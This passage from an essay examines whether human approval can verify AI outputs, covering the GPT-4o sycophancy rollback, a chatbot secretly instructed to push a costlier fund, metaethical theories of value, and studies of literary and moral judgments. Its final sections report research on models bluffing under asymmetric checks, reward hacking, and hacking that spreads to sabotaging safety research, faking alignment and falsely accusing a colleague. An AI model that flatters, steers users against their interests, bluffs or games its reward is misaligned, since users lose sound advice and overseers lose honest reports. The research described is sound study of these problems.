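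People's impressions of how competent, useful and close the model seemed changed over time, and Akbulut and colleagues attribute this more to repeated use than to personalisation. If so, a person may rate the model differently on the fifth day than on the first, even though its advice is no better. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and received advice. Talking to the models could also change how willing people said they were to ask other people for advice.

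All three groups used a model every day, so the study had no comparison group that didn't. Its research questions covered closeness, reliance on the model and the sharing of personal information, but not whether anyone's relationships improved. The British trial did compare personalisation with an outcome, well-being. People whose model had personal information followed its advice more often and scored 0.05 points higher in well-being at the last session than people whose model had none, but they did no better than the hobby group.

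### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Many developers already collect approval from ordinary users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under answers. In late April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

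The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose training uses the score

total = main reward + w × user reward

where w is the weight on users' clicks. A frank reply gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.6 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 0.5, the frank reply wins by 1.10 to 1.05. If w is 1, the flattering reply wins by 1.5 to 1.4. Neither component has changed its verdict on either reply, but training now favours flattery.

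Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard tests also looked good, though none measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

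In this case, one group's approval conflicted with another's, and the testers' vague unease turned out to be the better guide. The episode is weaker evidence about outcomes than the experiments are, because neither statement reports measurements of what happened to people who took the model's advice. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once. Still, it reversed its decision after two days of watching how people used the model, including their feedback, without waiting to learn how the advice affected anyone's career or marriage.

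### A choice where the better answer is known

Researchers can more easily see how approval goes wrong when they know which advice is better. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) designed such a case at the University of Bayreuth in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants decided how much to invest in each of six periods, up to 100 units of play money, later exchanged for pounds. They then chose between two funds that followed the same imaginary share index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9 per cent of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3 per cent.

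If someone pays in x units each period, the fund finally pays out

(x − payment fee) × (1 − final fee) × G

G depends only on how the index moves, so it is the same for both funds. For someone who invests 100 units each period, the part that depends on the fees is 98 × 0.91, or 89.2, with fund A and 94 × 0.97, or 91.2, with fund B. Fund B therefore pays more whether the index rises or falls. For someone who invests 45 units, the figures are 39.1 and 37.8, so fund A pays more. Fund B becomes the better choice above about 67 units.

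With a career, nobody can observe both potential outcomes. With these funds, the researchers can calculate both for every investor.

Some investors received no advice. Others had to consult a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini that was secretly instructed to promote one randomly chosen fund. In one version, the chatbot appeared neutral. In the other, investors learned that it came from their bank and that the participant playing the bank would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. Afterwards, investors rated their satisfaction with the advice from 1 to 5.

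| Advice | Chose the better fund | Satisfaction |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 63.7% | |
| Neutral chatbot promoting the better fund | 87.2% | 4.08 |
| Neutral chatbot promoting the worse fund | 34.4% | 3.75 |
| Bank's chatbot promoting the better fund | 90.0% | 3.98 |
| Bank's chatbot promoting the worse fund | 35.2% | 3.76 |

When the researchers asked the same model to identify the better fund for 1,000 randomly drawn investment amounts, it was right 99 per cent of the time, so the chatbot's bad advice did not come from a lack of skill. Its effect on investors' choices depended on what it was instructed to promote, and knowing about the bank's interest did not make investors noticeably more resistant. Human advisers with no financial training, who earned a commission for selling one of the funds, moved people's choices in the same directions but less strongly.

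Satisfaction partly reflected the quality of the advice. It was 0.33 points lower when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund, a difference too large to put down to chance. A developer could therefore tell which chatbot gave better advice by averaging hundreds of ratings. But such a small drop gave little indication that the advice had cut the share of correct choices from 87.2 to 34.4 per cent.

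Even that warning may have come only from people who saw through the advice. When the neutral chatbot promoted the better fund, 12.8 per cent of investors rejected its recommendation, compared with 34.4 per cent when it promoted the worse one. Suppose that everyone who followed the chatbot was equally satisfied, whether its advice was good or bad, and that those who rejected it were about 1.5 points less satisfied. The different numbers of rejections would then lower average satisfaction by

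(0.344 − 0.128) × 1.5 ≈ 0.32

That is almost the whole observed gap, even though none of the people the chatbot misled in this example would have noticed anything. The averages do not show whether this happened. If it did, ratings would become less informative as chatbots became more persuasive, because fewer people would reject bad advice.

Flattery could also offset a gap of this size. In the experiment on personal quarrels, it raised quality ratings by about half a point on a seven-point scale, roughly the same share of the scale as 0.33 points out of five. The settings are too different for a direct comparison, but a chatbot that praised investors while selling them the worse fund might lose little or no approval. Greubel and colleagues suggest that a firm could review its chatbot when satisfaction is unusually low, but they warn that measuring satisfaction cannot replace comparing the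 products.

### Whether slower and better-informed approval would do

A defender of approval can answer that these people judged too quickly or knew too little. On this view, the problem is how developers collect approval, and a patient, well-informed judge would have rejected both the flattery and the worse fund.

Some evidence suggests that approval tracks outcomes better when raters know more. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, buyers lowered their ratings once they learned whether the product met their needs. In the British trial, ratings collected weeks later agreed with the well-being scores on average. Cheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people might like flattery less if they recognized it. A rater who also heard the other person's side of a quarrel might be less impressed by a model that took the user's side.

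The fund experiment shows that giving people the relevant facts may not be enough. Investors could see both funds' fees, and finding the better fund required only multiplication. Among people who invested at least 67 units, 87.7 per cent chose the better fund without advice, but only 48.4 per cent did when the neutral chatbot promoted the other fund. The chatbot therefore talked many people out of a choice they would have made correctly on their own, and help with the calculation would have done more for them than extra time to think.

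Waiting would not have helped much either. Suppose a woman invests 100 units in each of the six periods, follows the chatbot's advice to choose fund A, and sees the index rise by 30 per cent every time. She pays in 600 units and receives about 1,479. She would probably be delighted with the advice, even though fund B would have paid her about 1,512. She is judging the advice after seeing exactly how her investment turned out, but she doesn't know how much she would have received from fund B.

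A judge who knew both outcomes would not make this mistake, and their approval would match a fact-relative score apart from any disagreement about values. For the funds, a developer can calculate both outcomes with a short formula, but a verifier could then use the same formula without anyone's approval. For the engineer's career, waiting longer or learning more about what happened to her would not reveal what would have happened had she chosen differently. Better-informed approval would therefore be more accurate, as the reply claims, but in most cases of personal advice, no judge can have all the information needed to make it reliable.

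Raters can still learn from average outcomes. If they knew from a randomised trial that one style of career advice had left thousands of people better off, they could score it higher without knowing whether it would help the engineer. The British trial offers little guidance of this kind. Emphasising safety or asking for concrete suggestions made no detectable difference to well-being, and personal information made only a small one. A rater comparing two sensible answers about a job offer would still have to rely mostly on their own judgment.

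## Is there a fact for moral and aesthetic approval to match?

Philosophers disagree about whether a rater who praises one eulogy over another can be mistaken. If there is a mistake, no calculation will show it, whereas a short calculation can show that an investor has praised the worse of two funds.

Some questions have answers that nobody can check, while others have no answer. Julius Caesar either sneezed on his tenth birthday or did not, but no record survives. There is no fact about whether Hamlet had a mole on his left shoulder, because Shakespeare made Hamlet up and never mentioned one.

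If the sisters' dispute over their father's eulogy has a correct answer, as the question about Caesar does, one sister may be right, and developers should look for raters who are right more often. If it has no correct answer, like the question about Hamlet, no rater can be more accurate than another, and developers need some other reason to prefer one rater's approval.

### A truth that approval can miss

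Moral realists hold that moral claims concern facts that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, and some philosophers think the same about beauty. If they are right, a rater's approval of a eulogy is evidence of how good it is, and that evidence is stronger the more often the rater's verdicts are true.

Realists can accept that the sisters might disagree even if they knew every non-evaluative fact. Two mathematicians who accept the same axioms can disagree about an unproved conjecture, and one of them is still wrong.

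The main objection is that nobody can check approval against moral facts the way we can check a thermometer in ice water. We can test a moral judgment only against other moral judgments. Careful, well-informed people have also disagreed for centuries, which makes it natural to suspect that there are no moral facts for them to detect.

Realists reply that people also disagree for centuries about matters of fact. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed in *Of the Standard of Taste* that the philosophies of Aristotle, Epicurus and Descartes had each given way to a rival, while readers had continued to admire Virgil. Nobody concludes from the failure of old theories of nature that there are no facts about nature. This is a defence of the existence of moral facts, but developers cannot use it to find them.

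### Deserving approval and getting it

Fitting-attitude theories also define goodness through approval, but in these theories a good thing is one that *merits* a favourable attitude, whether or not people actually approve of it. *The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 2004) traces the idea to Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1889 that a thing is good when love for it is correct. In T. M. Scanlon's version, a good thing has other properties that give people reasons to respond favourably. For example, a eulogy might be good because its honesty and warmth are reasons to admire it.

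Approval can be mistaken, since a dull speech can win applause it doesn't merit. A rater's approval is evidence that an answer has features worth approving of only if the rater was responding to those features. A better rater notices more of them and ignores everything else. New facts can settle a dispute if one side has missed a reason. For example, people who disagree about whether a speech should mention a father's drinking might agree once they learn that he had asked for it to be mentioned. New facts may not settle a dispute between people who know all the reasons but weigh them differently.

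The best-known objection is the wrong-kind-of-reason problem. If someone offers a rater £50 to admire a dull eulogy, the rater has a reason to admire it, but the eulogy is no better. If "good" simply meant "such that there is reason to admire it", a bribe could make a bad speech good. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen take another example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a demon will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a saucer of mud. You have an excellent reason to prefer the mud even though it is worthless.

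One reply uses a distinction of Parfit's to count only reasons that come from the object. The £50 comes from admiring the eulogy, while honesty is a feature of the eulogy itself. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen doubt that this is enough, because facts about an object are hard to separate from facts about attitudes towards it. For example, the eulogy also has the feature that admiring it earns £50.

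They prefer to require that the reason also be what the admiration is based on. A mourner can admire the speech for its honesty but not for the £50. They think this requirement works in most cases but fails in a few special ones, so they are unsure whether the problem can be solved. Ingmar Persson thinks the problem is less serious, because the money is a reason to *want* to admire the speech, not a reason to admire it.

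Developers cannot tell from a click alone why a rater preferred an answer. The rater may have admired it or may have wanted to finish the batch. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked people to compare pieces of prose. They paid judges the same whichever text the judges preferred, and asked them to explain each choice in a few sentences that referred to passages in the text. Equal pay removed any financial reason to favor one text, but judges could still have hurried. The explanations give some evidence that the judges were responding to the writing.

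### The verdict of an ideal judge

Hume considers the view that "all sentiment is right", since a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. But he observes that nobody takes seriously a critic who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton. He therefore makes the joint verdict of "true judges" the standard. A true judge has good sense, a delicate taste that picks up small details, long practice, wide experience of comparing works, and no prejudice.

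Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them. When the cask is empty, an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

The key shows that the two men could detect leather and iron, but not that those flavours make a wine worse. Developers run the same kind of test, with the same limit, when they plant flaws in answers to see whether raters notice them. Hume adds that the men's taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the cask, though this would have been harder to prove.

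He also offers a test of time, though a developer would have to wait centuries for the outcome. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years ago and still pleased readers in Paris and London in Hume's day. An author's friends, enemies and fashionable admirers die, so admiration that outlasts them is better evidence of merit than early success.

A developer could try to avoid the wait by having judges rank unsigned poems from the 1820s, some still in print and others long forgotten. But a language model would probably recognise the famous ones, and poems also survive because schools teach them. In his essay, Hume thought it as absurd to call John Bunyan the equal of Joseph Addison as to call Ogilby the equal of Milton, but Bunyan is now at least as widely admired as Addison. The test of time cannot show whether Hume was prejudiced or fashion has changed.

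Critics object that Hume's standard is circular, because we would need to know which works are good before we could identify the good judges. Hume argues that whether a person has practice, good sense or a prejudice is a question of fact, which people can investigate without first agreeing about any particular poem. This answers much of the objection, but it does not explain why his five qualities of a good judge matter more than others, such as kindness.

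Hume accepted that some disagreements remain even among good judges. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at any age. So if the sisters differ only in temperament, perhaps neither is wrong. Hume was less tolerant about morals, and thought that a poem was worse if it portrayed vicious conduct without condemning it.

Roderick Firth applied a similar idea to ethics in 1952. According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, his ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. The observer is also "omnipercipient", roughly meaning able to imagine vividly what everyone involved goes through. Jason Kawall stresses that, on such theories, the observer makes acts right by approving of them, rather than merely detecting which acts are right.

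In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1999) defines value by our own dispositions instead of an observer's. He holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. This makes value a matter of human psychology, which researchers could in principle study. People can still be wrong about what is valuable, because they can be wrong about what they would value under those conditions.

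On all three accounts, a rater's approval is evidence of what a better-placed judge would approve of. Better raters are better informed, less biased and more practised, so these theories give the clearest support for improving judges. New facts could settle many disputes, because the ideal judge would know all the facts. But two people could meet every condition for being an ideal judge and still react differently, and then there may be no answer.

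A more troubling objection is that value would depend on our psychology, so cruelty would have been good if people had been disposed to enjoy it under ideal conditions. Lewis says that his theory does not quite imply this but comes "too close for comfort". A defender can tie the definition to people as they actually are, so that cruelty stays bad even if our descendants come to love it. Without a restriction like this, a developer could make its model's answers good by letting the model gradually change people's tastes.

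### Attitudes without a further fact

Expressivists think that calling a eulogy good expresses an attitude and does not describe a fact about its merit. If they are right, approval is evidence only of how the rater feels. One objection is that this view implies nobody could be mistaken in approving of anything, yet people do say, "I was wrong to like that speech."

Expressivists reply that this sentence expresses disapproval of one's earlier attitude. Similarly, they think that calling one rater better than another endorses the way the better rater forms attitudes, perhaps calmly and with full information. An expressivist and a realist could therefore hire the same raters. But if those raters knew everything relevant and still disagreed, the realist would say that someone was wrong, while the expressivist would say that there was nothing left to discover and that the raters could only persuade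 each other, compromise or vote.

Relativists hold that there is a fact about whether something is good by the standards of a particular community. In the simplest version, an opinion poll can verify answers to a value-laden task by establishing what the community approves of. A good rater is a typical member of the community or an outsider who knows it well. Learning more about the community's standards could settle a dispute among its members, but not a dispute between communities. A developer would also have to choose which community's standards to use. For a eulogy, the community might be the family, the congregation or everyone who uses the model.

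Simple relativism implies that reformers are always wrong. Someone who condemned slavery in a town where most people approved of it would have been mistaken by definition. A relativist can answer that a community's standards depend on more than its current opinions, and that the reformer was appealing to principles her neighbours already accepted. That answer moves relativism close to Lewis's theory, and a poll of current opinion would no longer be enough to establish those standards.

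Relativism also makes it hard to explain how two communities can disagree. If each is describing its own standards, both can be right. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth's theory avoids this difficulty. When two people argue about whether an act is right, both are making claims about the same ideal observer, so at most one of them is correct.

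### A judgment on assisted dying

A legislator asks a language model whether to vote for a bill that would let doctors prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill adults who request them. Most of the work in answering is factual, although the question sounds like a single value judgment. The bill and the figures in this example are invented.

| Part of the judgment | What could score it |
|---|---|
| How many doctors must confirm that a patient is dying | The text of the bill |
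| How many people died under a similar law abroad last year | Official records |
| How many people will use the new law in its third year | A count three years after it takes effect |
| Whether parliament will extend the law to people who are not dying within ten years | The statute book in ten years |
| How long a particular patient would have lived without the drug | Nothing, if the patient takes it |
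| How many patients would not have asked without pressure from relatives | Estimates from interviews and comparisons between regions |
| Whether the law is right, given all of this | No agreed fact |

A verifier can score the first two rows during training. The two forecasts can be given a Brier score once the results are known, and a developer could train the model on similar forecasts about older laws. A doctor's estimate that a patient has six months to live without the drug can be tested on patients who decline it, but those who take it may differ from them in ways that affect survival.

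Now imagine that three legislators accept the same figures. Each year 500 people will use the law, five of them only because relatives pressured them. The first legislator supports the bill because 495 people will get the death they want. The second thinks five such deaths are too many but would support a version that led to only one. The third believes that doctors must never help end a life, even if nobody is under pressure.

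Better evidence could change two of these votes. If the true number under pressure were 50, the first legislator might oppose the bill, and if it were zero, the second would support it. No figure would change the third legislator's vote. Evidence can therefore narrow the dispute considerably without ending it. A realist would add that at least one of the three is mistaken about the part that evidence can't settle, and a simple relativist would ask what their country's standards are.

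A developer who trains a model to give a verdict has to choose a side where people disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early system that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, the ethicist rated how strongly four duties applied (respecting the patient's choices, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and then marked the right response. The software derived a rule that fitted all the verdicts. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it predicted what its trainer would advise.

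Reward models can learn from people who disagree, but training can then hide the disagreement. If 60 per cent of raters prefer an answer supporting a bill and 40 per cent prefer one opposing it, the usual preference formula scores the supporting answer about 0.4 points higher. With no penalty for drifting from its original version, the model being trained gets the highest average reward by giving the supporting answer every time.

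### What experts and other readers like

If Hume is right, practised judges should agree with one another more than other people do. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, measured this for literary prose. Three language models and writers from leading American creative-writing programmes used the same instructions and sample passages to write up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Then 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

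In a second version, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table shows the results for writing quality. An odds ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI text, and below 1 the human text. Agreement is 0 when readers agree no more often than by chance, and 1 when they always agree.

| Writing quality | Trained writers | General readers |
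|---|---:|---:|
| Odds ratio, ordinary models | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Agreement, ordinary models | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Odds ratio, fine-tuned model | 1.87 | 5.42 |
| Agreement, fine-tuned model | 0.67 | 0.12 |

A developer testing ordinary models would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which group they asked. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text, and the general readers preferred it more strongly. The trained writers' change of preference was not a contradiction, because they were judging different passages. Clichés had counted against the ordinary models, and fine-tuning removed many of the habits that made the text recognizable as AI writing.

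The agreement score, called kappa, corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

General readers chose the fine-tuned model's text about 70 per cent of the time. Two readers choosing at random at that rate would agree on 58 per cent of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²). The general readers' kappa of 0.12 means they agreed on only about 63 per cent. Trained writers chose the model's text 58 per cent of the time and agreed on about 84 per cent of pairs. A developer could survey thousands of general readers and measure precisely how often they prefer the model's text, but learn little about which passages are better.

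Chakrabarty and Dhillon report related results from an experiment that also used 28 expert judges, 50 authors and the same three ordinary models, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7 per cent of comparisons with ordinary models, but preferred the AI text in 62 per cent after fine-tuning. The judges' explanations suggest that experts and general readers applied different standards. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and how easy a passage was to follow, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery, syntax and the inner lives of characters.

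Earlier research shows the same division. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists six comparisons of human and AI writing. Average readers judged two of them and rated the AI higher, while literary experts judged two others and rated the human writers higher.

These results fit Hume's prediction, but a relativist could attribute them to the experts' similar backgrounds. The experts all lived in the United States, most were between 25 and 35, and nearly all had trained in similar programmes. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who says such programmes moved from the slogan "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s, so a panel from 1948 might have agreed just as closely on different verdicts. Repeating the experiment with judges trained in Lagos, Tokyo and Buenos Aires would help, because any agreement among them would be harder to explain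 by shared training.

After learning that they had preferred AI text, some of the writers began to doubt their own criteria, and others came to see the purpose of writing as lying in the process and intention behind it rather than in the quality of the prose. Hume might call this shift prejudice, since the words on the page had not changed. But a fitting-attitude theorist could regard authorship as a proper reason to value a text. Mourners may rightly value a daughter's words about her father more than identical words from a program. If so, blind comparisons leave out part of what makes a eulogy good.

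### Model advice on moral dilemmas

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. The Decoder's article on an early version of the study, *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, reports that 900 people judged advice on 50 dilemmas and saw no significant difference in nuance.

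People with more training in ethics were not clearly less likely to prefer AI advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared Appiah's answers to 20 dilemmas with answers by the older GPT-4, which had been given one of his replies as a style example. The 187 participants included business students and a small expert panel of academics and clergy. When they saw both answers without knowing the source, participants found GPT-4's more useful 57 per cent of the time. The figure was 59.6 per cent for people recruited online, 51.3 per cent for the business students and 55.5 per cent for the experts. Only 17 experts took part, so their result is compatible with a clear preference either way.

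Approval also depended on whether people knew the source. In a second experiment with 642 people, 72.6 per cent said, before seeing any advice, that they would rather hear from a human expert than an AI. Among people who read both answers with the sources labelled, 53.2 per cent preferred the human's, compared with 46.3 per cent of those who read them without labels. The answers were the same in both conditions, so a developer using these ratings would have to decide whether the label was a legitimate reason to prefer an answer.

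None of these studies had known right answers to check the advice against. A rating for "correct" shows only that a person thought the advice was correct, and Meincke and colleagues asked only about usefulness. Style may account for some of the approval. In an earlier experiment, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by people (*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 2024). A reply to that study, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to the way the model writes.

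Repeating a question can reveal errors that ratings miss. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull a lever that would divert a runaway trolley, killing one person instead of several. The model answered yes 41.5 per cent of the time and no 30.7 per cent, and otherwise mostly avoided a clear answer. Another OpenAI model, o1-mini, said yes 99.2 per cent of the time.

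If the trolley question has one right answer, GPT-4o gave the wrong one at least 30.7 per cent of the time, whichever answer is right. A developer can work this out by comparing repeated replies, without settling the moral question, but a rater who sees a single well-argued reply can't tell that the next one may argue the opposite. Consistency is only a partial check, because a model that always said yes would pass it even if the right answer were no.

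Maier, who worked on another study of models' moral advice, told PsyPost that high ratings do not mean the advice is sounder (*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Maier's study found that models favoured inaction even more than people do and had a systematic bias between "yes" and "no" that people did not share.

### Why agreement is not verification

Agreement is good evidence when raters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 independent raters are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. In both cases, the developer sees a split of about 60 to 40 and cannot tell from it which side is right. Finding out how reliable the raters are requires some cases with known answers, and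 moral and aesthetic questions rarely have them.

Raters who share a teacher, a culture or a tendency to trust confident prose are not independent, so a hundred of them may provide little more evidence than one. The model may also cause their agreement. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one life to save five, and its advice shifted people's moral judgments. If a model persuades its raters before they judge it, their approval partly measures its persuasiveness.

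On the simplest form of relativism, a fair survey of the right community would verify a judgment, because the community's approval is the fact in question. On the other views that allow for a fact, raters can all agree and still be wrong. In Hume's story, one taster detected leather in the wine and the other iron. The bystanders agreed that both were talking nonsense, but the key on a leather thong at the bottom of the cask showed that both were right.

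## Can good conduct be trusted where nobody can check?

Raters can agree and still be wrong, so a developer may want a model that behaves well whether or not raters approve. One proposal is to train honesty and care on tasks with known answers, then rely on those traits in tasks without them. A model that has learned to admit when its program fails a test might then also admit to an engineer that it can't tell whether a startup's invoices are genuine.

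### The case for training honesty on known facts

Honesty is often easier to check than quality. Software can check whether a model opened the notes it claims to have read for a eulogy, even though no verifier can determine whether the eulogy is good. Developers can sometimes also check whether a model acts in the user's interests. If two funds differ only in their fees, for example, developers could reward a chatbot for recommending the cheaper one even when its instructions mention a commission on the other.

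As with skill, the model may already have a general idea of honesty from pretraining and need only a little training to act on it. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) proposed a version of this idea for reward models in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. Developers would train a reward model on examples that people can judge with confidence, such as a grocery list for a healthy meal, and hope that it applies the same standard to work too advanced for people to judge.

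*Spilling the Beans* (2025) offers some direct evidence. Researchers trained models to admit their errors, and the models became more honest in settings very different from the training, including about hidden objectives the researchers had given them. Liang and colleagues found a similar effect in shop chatbots, which made up less information on unrelated tests after training on simulated hindsight.

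However, the models in *Spilling the Beans* received their hidden objectives in written instructions, along with an order not to reveal them. The paper describes this as a weak incentive for secrecy. A model that acquired an objective during training might have stronger reasons to hide it, or might pursue it without being able to describe it.

### Checks that can teach bluffing

Training on checkable tasks doesn't automatically reward honesty, because many checks can confirm one answer but not the opposite one. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) describes a model that must say whether a program is correct. One program should find the nth term of a sequence that rises by equal steps, but it subtracts 2 from n where it should subtract 1. The model can call the program buggy and give an input that exposes the error. For example, if the sequence starts at 1 and rises by 2, the fifth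 term is 9, but the program returns 7.

A test can confirm that verdict, but no set of tests can prove that a program is correct. A developer who rewards the answer "correct" will therefore also reward it for some programs with undiscovered bugs. Bottman and Oblomkov imitated this by paying b for "correct" without checking and r for "buggy" with an input that really exposed an error. If a share p of the model's inputs succeed, then on a buggy program the bluff earns b and the honest attempt earns p × r on average. Honesty should survive if

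p × r ÷ b > 1

Suppose p is 0.7 and r is 1. If the reward for "correct" is 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and honesty gets more reward. If the reward for "correct" is 0.8, the ratio is about 0.88, so the model gets more reward by bluffing, even though it could expose most of the bugs.

They tested this on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended in near-total bluffing. Some runs just above 1 drifted towards it at first but then recovered. They drifted because the answer "correct" also earns reward when a program is correct.

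A run that started with a ratio slightly below 1 could also recover if practice raised p quickly enough. On one kind of logic puzzle, four runs that started at a ratio of 0.95 became less honest, then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent honest verdicts. In four control runs, honest attempts earned a random reward whose average stayed at its starting level, so getting better at them did not increase the average reward. All four of these runs ended up bluffing almost every time.

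Rewarding "buggy" too heavily also did harm. At a reward ratio of 3, two coding models recognised correct programs as correct only 45 and 52 per cent of the time.

On one type of logic puzzle, the researchers fitted a simple detector to the model's internal activity before training. The detector could still identify the correct verdict after the model had learned to bluff. The model had apparently kept the information but given the answer that earned reward.

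The models were small, and "honesty" here means only giving the right verdict on the items where bluffing is rewarded. But checks outside software also can often prove a fault without being able to rule one out. An auditor can prove fraud by finding one forged invoice, but can't prove that every invoice is genuine. A model rewarded for calling companies sound whenever no fraud has been found could learn the same bluff.

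### What reward models learned from easy examples

Clymer and colleagues tested their own proposal by training reward models to choose the better of two answers on one kind of task and then evaluating them on another. They built 69 such pairs of tasks. The reward models were based on LLaMA-30B, an early Meta language model.

The model's skill at judging answers often carried over well to other subjects. After training on Python programming, it chose the better answer to questions about American history 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This was 87 per cent of the accuracy it could reach with training on history itself.

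Specially designed questions then showed that the model had learned something other than following instructions. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks and not to use capitals, even though capitals would earn the writer $100. Reward models often preferred answers that broke such instructions and earned the money. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones.

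The researchers suggest that the models had learned to recognise the helpful, ordinary person who appears in internet text. Such a person usually gives the answer that the instruction asks for, so favouring that person's answers and following the instruction lead to the same choice on most questions. Picking whichever answer was more predictable as text, which required no training, matched the trained model's choices on 70 per cent of test examples, while those choices were right on only 66 per cent.

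Larger models did better when the subject changed, but on average they did no better on the questions designed to reveal a wrong standard. Clymer and colleagues also tried seven techniques to improve the results. On 6 of the 15 hardest pairs, even the best technique did little or no better than chance.

These models are now old, and they judged answers instead of writing them, but the difficulty they illustrate does not depend on their age. The rules "say what is true" and "say what the checker will confirm" lead to the same answer on every task with a perfect checker. They can lead to different answers only where there is no checker, so success on checkable tasks can't show which rule a model has learned.

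### Whether cheating spreads

Bad conduct learned on checkable tasks could spread too. In a November 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks that allowed reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned.

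Jose and Stastny, who worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found a similar effect. They gave a 70-billion-parameter model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that it could score well by cheating, and hinted at how to do so. They then looked for misconduct in other scenarios. In one, the model was an assistant at a trading firm and could gain influence by falsely accusing a human colleague of a violation. The model showed clearly more misconduct in runs where it had learned to cheat than in runs where it hadn't.

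How far the misconduct spread depended on how the researchers described the cheating. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved elsewhere about as much as models that had never cheated. This is probably because cheating with permission does not teach a model that it is the sort of system that breaks rules. However, Golechha and colleagues, whose tests Jose and Stastny adapted, had found no measurable benefit from such permission in the models they tried.

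Jose and Stastny then tried giving the permission before the coding practice, by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct. The model expressed this view, defended it when challenged and approved of its own cheating. But after the coding practice, it behaved worse than models not trained on the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misconduct, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

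A developer who relied on the model's answers about its beliefs would have expected the opposite. The documents could influence later learning when they created a new association, such as one between reward hacking and a particular ethical stance, but not when they had to overcome the existing association between cheating and bad character. A model's answers about its values are therefore a poor guide to how further training will change it.

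Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found no wider misconduct in two models that had learned to cheat. They trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wide range of coding tasks with flawed scoring and, unlike Jose and Stastny, gave no hints. Both models learned to cheat and also cheated on some new tasks, including a chess environment. But training made essentially no difference to their results on tests for sabotage, cooperation with criminals and similar misconduct. When the researchers added an instruction that called cheating profoundly unsafe, the models learned to ignore it but still showed no wider misconduct.

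Both models do become broadly misaligned when they learn by imitating bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks for coding tasks rather than a general disposition, though they accept that longer training might have produced one. They also report that the UK AI Security Institute reproduced the cheating in Anthropic's experiment but found wider misconduct only in some models and runs.

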